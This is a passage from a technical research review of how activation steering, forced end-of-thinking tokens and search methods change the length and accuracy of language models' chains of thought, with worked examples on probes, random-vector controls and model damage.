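| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DEER | 3,262 | 1,252 | 4,514 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DynaSoR | 2,284 | 1,761 | 4,045 |

With DEER, QwQ-32B's thinking fell by 44% but its total output by only 9%.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models attend too little to a token they didn't write, so they added a constant to the inserted token's attention score while the model wrote its answer. In the 14-billion-parameter distillation the constant was 4, which multiplies the token's weight relative to any other token by e⁴, or about 55. With DEER, the share of responses that resumed reasoning fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667, and overall accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. But the resumed reasoning had been making up for some of what the forced ending removed. Among the responses that had resumed reasoning without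 the constant, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH500 and from 84.1% to 68.2% on GSM8K.

When they also banned the second end-of-thinking token, the answers grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%, so the model kept reasoning without the marker. A model usually produces this token when it has finished thinking, but inserting the token doesn't make the model finish. This also limits what we can learn by raising or lowering the token's logit, since the thinking may move into the answer. Sheng and colleagues' steering results don't seem to have this problem, because the length of the answers hardly changed.

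### Finding shorter chains for the same question

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that models can recognise the right moment to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. In three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, over half of the correct responses to MATH500 problems continued for further steps after the right answer first appeared.

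One method replaces sampling with a search that keeps four partial chains at a time. At every token, it extends each chain with its eight most likely next tokens and keeps the four results with the highest average log-probability per token. The search ends when one of them produces the end-of-thinking token. On 100 MATH500 problems, the 7-billion-parameter distillation scored 92% with 2,213 thinking tokens, compared with 84% and 3,126 tokens for random sampling. When the search instead kept the chains whose latest token was most likely, accuracy fell to 79% with 1,712 tokens, so the probability of the latest token alone is a poor guide to when the model should stop.

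With the first kind of search, the end-of-thinking token was almost always the model's most likely next token by the time it appeared. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model knows it should stop, but it is partly a result of the method. Chains with the same earlier text differ only in their last token, so the search tends to drop a chain that ends in an unlikely stop token. The random baseline sampled from the model's full, unsharpened probabilities, which lets in more unlikely words than the usual settings do. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding those words rather than from better timing.

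Models trained with the search also write shorter chains when it is turned off. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in which two of every eight attempts came from a version of the search that works one paragraph at a time. With ordinary sampling after training, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model used 2,141 tokens on MATH500, down from 3,871, and its accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. The same training without the search gave 3,219 tokens and 92.0% accuracy.

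### Which findings need a plan

These results could all occur without the model deciding in advance how long to think. A model that works until its answer seems settled would stop sooner when steered towards confidence, write less when it can't easily write "Wait", and resume work that a forced ending had interrupted. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, everything up to the proposal was the same with and without steering, so an earlier plan can't explain the difference in length afterwards.

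Koh and colleagues found a correlation between how much reasoning was removed and how much the model resumed. This is the closest we have to evidence that a model plans how much to think, because a model with a fixed quota would keep thinking until it was met. However, an unfinished solution would produce the same correlation. Ending the thinking just after the model first reaches the right answer, but before its usual rechecks, would help distinguish these explanations. A model with a quota would resume thinking, whereas one that stops when its work is done should mostly go on to the answer.

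Sheng and colleagues' results can also be explained without a plan, since their probe may only measure how much work a question takes and they steered throughout the chain. If steering only at the question's tokens changed the chain's length while its opening words were held fixed, explaining that would require a plan, but none of the studies covered so far reports this test. The experiments on confidence and forced endings are also consistent with a rough plan that the model revises as it works.

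## Separating difficulty, length and damage to the model

A chain of thought can also change length because the added vector has damaged the model. Steering strongly enough along almost any direction garbles the text. The model may then repeat itself up to the token limit, as Lugoloobi and Russell's small model did when they steered it towards "harder". Or it may fail to give a readable answer, which could explain the below-chance GPQA score in Sheng and colleagues' tests. An experiment on difficulty therefore has to rule out both damage and a separate length signal.

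### Leaving the activation manifold

While a model processes ordinary text, its activations occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors. Researchers call this region the activation manifold. The later layers learned to process activations from this region, and a large added vector may move an activation so far outside it that these layers no longer produce sensible text.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to predict how the effects of steering change with its strength. The paper measures preference and utility using pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Preference is how strongly the model favours one answer over the other, and utility is how much probability it gives the two together. Suppose an unsteered model gives the favourable review a probability of 0.3 and the unfavourable one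 0.1. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 1.1 and their sum is 0.4. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.001, the logarithm rises to 3.4 but the sum falls to 0.031. The model now prefers the favourable review more strongly, but it gives almost all of the probability to other text. Some of that text may be garbled and some may be other coherent reviews, so utility is only a rough measure of damage.

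Xu and colleagues describe the damage with a validity factor, D, which falls from 1 towards 0 as steering moves the activation off the manifold:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m is the steering strength, m₀ is the strength at which the activation lies on the manifold, and L and p set how quickly validity falls. The preference log-odds are then (αm + β) × D(m) + b, where α measures how well the added vector lines up with the property, and β and b are constants. Utility depends on m only through D. For example, let α = 1, β = b = 0, m₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = 1. As the strength rises from 2 to 10 to 20, D falls from 0.96 to 0.5 to 0.2, while the preference log-odds rise from 1.9 to 5 and then fall to 4.

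They fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B while steering properties such as power-seeking. Preference rose in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength. The curves explained over 95% of the variance in most cases, but the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, because D has separate values for positive and negative strengths. A formula this flexible could fit many smooth curves. The fit also uses only the steering strength, not a measured distance from the manifold, so it doesn't confirm that leaving the manifold causes the damage.

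Xu and colleagues didn't test thinking length, but their results suggest that the effects of small steering strengths are the most reliable, because damage to the model grows as steering gets stronger in either direction. Merzouk and colleagues' results at layer 24 are consistent with this, since length changed steadily at moderate strengths but jumped at the largest positive one.

### Random vectors can change answers too

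To check for damage, researchers often add a random vector of the same size as the steering vector. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this while studying whether chat models settle on an answer before they write their chain of thought. They gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, yes/no questions from four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They took the average activation at the last prompt token for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". On three of the four tasks, the resulting direction predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9 for nearly every model.

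They then added the vector at every generated token, pushing the model towards the answer it had not given. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same size at right angles to it. Their vector flipped more answers than the random ones in every model and task, but the random vectors also flipped many. The random flip rate levelled off near 50%, which is what guessing would produce, because a guess on a yes/no question differs from the original answer half the time. A vector that flips 60% of answers may therefore be doing little more than destroying the model's reasoning. Unreadable answers also became more common as steering strength increased, and most tests had to stop early because of them.

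The chains behind the flipped answers show both damage and control. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify them, and in a sample of 200, 108 contained false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Such chains became more common at higher steering strengths. Another 47 reasoned logically from a false statement, as when a model called Lionel Messi a basketball player. Damage alone doesn't easily explain these 47, because the false statement had to support the new answer.

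Damage to the model can move its yes/no answers only as far as guessing, but thinking length is limited only by the token cap. A random vector could therefore change length by a large factor. Most of the length studies also steer at every generated token, as Cox and colleagues did, so small disturbances can build up.

However, a random vector of the same size as the steering vector may not do the same amount of damage. Suppose activations normally vary by about 10 units along the steering direction but by only 1 unit along a random direction. A push of 20 units is then twice the normal variation along the steering direction but 20 times that along the random one. The random vector may do more damage because it produces such unusual activations, or less because later layers ignore a direction that hardly varies. It would be fairer to choose the random vector's strength so that it causes as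 many unreadable answers as the steering vector, and then compare the thinking lengths.

Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Their direction predicted its answers on one task with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering hardly changed the answers, even on that task. They suggest that a reasoning model works out more of its answer in the chain of thought.

### Directions that are easy to read but weak to steer

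Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) directly compared reading and steering in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, a study of when models call a tool, such as a program that runs code. Each step of a solution had to begin with a heading, such as one for reasoning or one for code, so the researchers could record the activation when the model chose between them. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they built five directions, scaled them to the same size and added each at the headings on 200 new mathematics problems. The table shows how well each direction separated the two kinds of heading and the effect of steering with it.

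| Direction | AUROC | Tool calls per problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5 |
| Difference in means, adjusted for each number's variance | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5 |

The linear probe separated the headings perfectly, but steering with it left over five times as many tool calls as steering with the difference in means. The random vector may have removed about half of the calls, since the unsteered model made 3.53 calls per problem in the paper's main mathematics test. But the two tests may not be comparable, because steering with the difference in means left 0.82 calls in the main test and 0.235 in this one.

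A probe can separate two groups better than the difference in means and still steer worse. Suppose a network's activation has two numbers, x and y. For reasoning headings, x averages 10 and y averages 1, and for code headings both average 0. Within each group, x has a standard deviation of 5 and y has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best probe relies almost entirely on y because y separates the groups nearly perfectly. The difference in means, (10, 1), points mostly along x. If later layers use x to choose the heading, a push of 10 units along the difference in means changes x by almost 10, but a push of the same size along the probe's direction changes it by about 0.04.

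Gjølbye and colleagues got a null result with a length-free difficulty direction, but they took that direction from a probe. It may therefore have been a poor direction for steering even if the model uses difficulty to set length. A difference in means isn't always better, however. When Xu and colleagues steered Gemma towards psychopathic answers, a difference in means raised the score only from 50% to 53%, while vectors trained for steering reached 97% to 99%.

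### Directions for correct reasoning

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for a useful steering direction in a model small enough to test thoroughly. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on a puzzle where the goal is to combine six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step and can go back when a branch fails. Near the end of a solution, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right.

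They built correctness directions from probes and from differences in means, and also optimised vectors directly to make correct answers more likely. None reliably improved the model. When they steered attention heads, they corrected at most 5 of 256 answers. The difference in means that did so made 4 correct answers wrong, and the optimised vector made 3 wrong. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong. Steering at more points changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

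These tests would miss small gains, since one percentage point is only two or three problems out of 256. Correctness is also hard to steer, because adding an activation pattern that normally accompanies correct steps doesn't do the arithmetic. If the model uses this pattern to decide when to go back, strengthening it on a wrong branch could even keep the model there. Length should be easier to steer, because a length signal only has to change when the model stops.

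The vectors changed how long the solutions were and how often the model backtracked, but they did not consistently improve its reasoning. A vector built for something else can therefore change solution length, so a change in length alone is weak evidence about what the vector represents.

### Knowing where a decision is made may not be enough

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied single sign errors, such as a minus instead of a plus, in otherwise correct calculations by a model. They replayed the finished solutions and measured, after every layer, how strongly the model favoured the sign it had written. In five models and two tasks, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the errors. They then tried to change the sign by subtracting a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most. The table gives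 their results for determinants of 4×4 matrices, as percentages.

| Model | Errors peaking in last quarter | Wrong minus signs flipped | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72 | 39 | 59 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80 | 28 | 42 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 35 | 95 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95 | 34 | 63 | 79 |
| Phi-4 14B | 97 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Phi-4 had the most consistent location and the weakest response, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted before they scored the new cases. About 15 of its late layers help produce the sign, and the chosen sign typically led the other by 17.8 logits, or odds of over 50 million to one. Replacing the outputs of the 15 most important layers with their averages reduced this lead by only 1.34 logits. The success rate also varied by task. On integrals, subtracting the direction flipped 13 of 14 new errors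 in Llama but only about 4% in Phi-4.

In Llama, subtracting the direction broke 95% of the correct minus signs and none of the correct plus signs, so it represents a minus sign rather than an error. Agarwal and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had cases where a minus sign was correct. An experiment on thinking length needs similar cases, such as easy questions that take many tokens, to separate length from difficulty.

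In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, a random vector of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, far fewer than in Cox and colleagues' experiments. Most of the difference is probably because Agarwal and colleagues intervened at a single token in a finished solution, while Cox and colleagues steered every token of a new one. Length experiments that steer throughout the chain are closer to Cox and colleagues' design, so the sign result doesn't justify skipping the random control in them.

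Phi-4 also strengthens the doubt about Gjølbye and colleagues' null result, which came from steering a single layer.

### Difficulty after correcting for length

Researchers can also separate difficulty from length statistically. Gjølbye and colleagues treated each chain of thought as a path through activation space, recording the activations at every tenth token in five layers. They compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary ones on 500 problems each from programming, MATH and a set of logic puzzles. They measured each path's directness, which is the distance between its start and end divided by the total distance travelled. A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 units north ends 5 units from its start, so its directness is 5/7, or 0.71.

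Longer paths are usually less direct, even if nothing about the reasoning has changed. If every step went in a random direction, directness would be about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Suppose an easy problem takes 100 steps with a directness of 0.10 and a hard one takes 400 steps with a directness of 0.07. The hard problem's path is less direct, but more direct than we would expect for its length. To correct for length, Gjølbye and colleagues predicted directness from the logarithm of the chain's length and kept only the part that length didn't predict.

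The correction reversed the result on programming problems, where the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness in reasoning models went from −0.73 to +0.41. The corrected figure for ordinary models was −0.04. The corrected medians for reasoning and ordinary models were +0.05 and −0.11 on MATH, and +0.26 and +0.24 on the logic puzzles. The difference between the two kinds of model is therefore clear only in programming, where the pattern was already visible in the first tenth of the chain.

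This suggests that the activations contain something related to difficulty that length doesn't capture, which is evidence against difficulty and length being a single quantity inside the network. The evidence is indirect because a chain's actual length is only a noisy measure of any internal length signal. Correcting for actual length would leave some of that signal behind, and the remainder could still correlate with difficulty.

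The result also comes from observation, not intervention. Gjølbye and colleagues compared different problems, and hard programming problems may differ from easy ones in topic or wording as well as difficulty. Correcting for length can also create a spurious link, because length depends partly on how the thinking went. If a hard problem takes no more tokens than an easy one, the model may have quickly found a neat solution or given up, and either could make its path unusually direct.

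Several checks reduce these doubts but don't remove them. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models in programming remained when the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect attempts separately, so giving up early can't easily explain it. It also remained under four length corrections, although its size varied. But when they steered along a difficulty probe, the shape of the path didn't change in step with the steering strength.

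Comparing hard and easy problems with chains of about the same length would give a difficulty vector without a probe. But matching on length could still select unusual hard problems, so the comparison would need problems that reliably take about the same number of tokens over many attempts.

### How much accuracy should change with length

Changes in accuracy can also help reveal damage. *To Think or Not to Think: Allocating Reasoning Where It Helps* found that natural differences in length affect accuracy mainly on questions that a model solves only some of the time. This limits how much accuracy should change when steering modestly changes length and nothing else.

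Suppose a model always solves 70% of the questions in a test, solves another 20% half of the time and never solves the remaining 10%. Its accuracy is 80%. If a better length raises its success rate on the partly solvable questions from 50% to 60%, accuracy rises by only 2 points. If it fails all the partly solvable questions, accuracy falls by 10 points. A larger fall would mean that the model is failing questions it normally always solves. Ordinary variation in length has little effect on those questions.

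By this standard, the Llama distillation's loss of over 12 points on AIME 2024 looks like damage, since Sheng and colleagues had shortened its thinking by only 6%. In Merzouk and colleagues' experiment, unsteered attempts at the same grade-school problem typically differed in length by about 15%. AIME questions may be more sensitive to length, but 6% is still a small cut to cause such a large loss. Sheng and colleagues' gains of less than one point on MATH500 are small enough for length alone to explain, if they aren't due to chance.

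The comparison works only for lengths the model would write without steering. It can't explain why the 7-billion-parameter distillation lost accuracy at Lin and colleagues' fastest setting, because steering had cut the average length by more than half. Such short thinking may leave out necessary work even if the model is otherwise undamaged.

Researchers could look for damage more directly by grouping questions by how often the unsteered model solves them. If steering changed length only modestly but lowered accuracy on the questions the model always solves, that would point to damage. Sheng and colleagues ran eight attempts per question, so their data could already support this test. They would need a second unsteered run for comparison, because the model has a 43% chance of solving a question in all eight attempts even if its usual success rate on that question is 90%. It would therefore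 sometimes fail questions in the "always solved" group even without steering.
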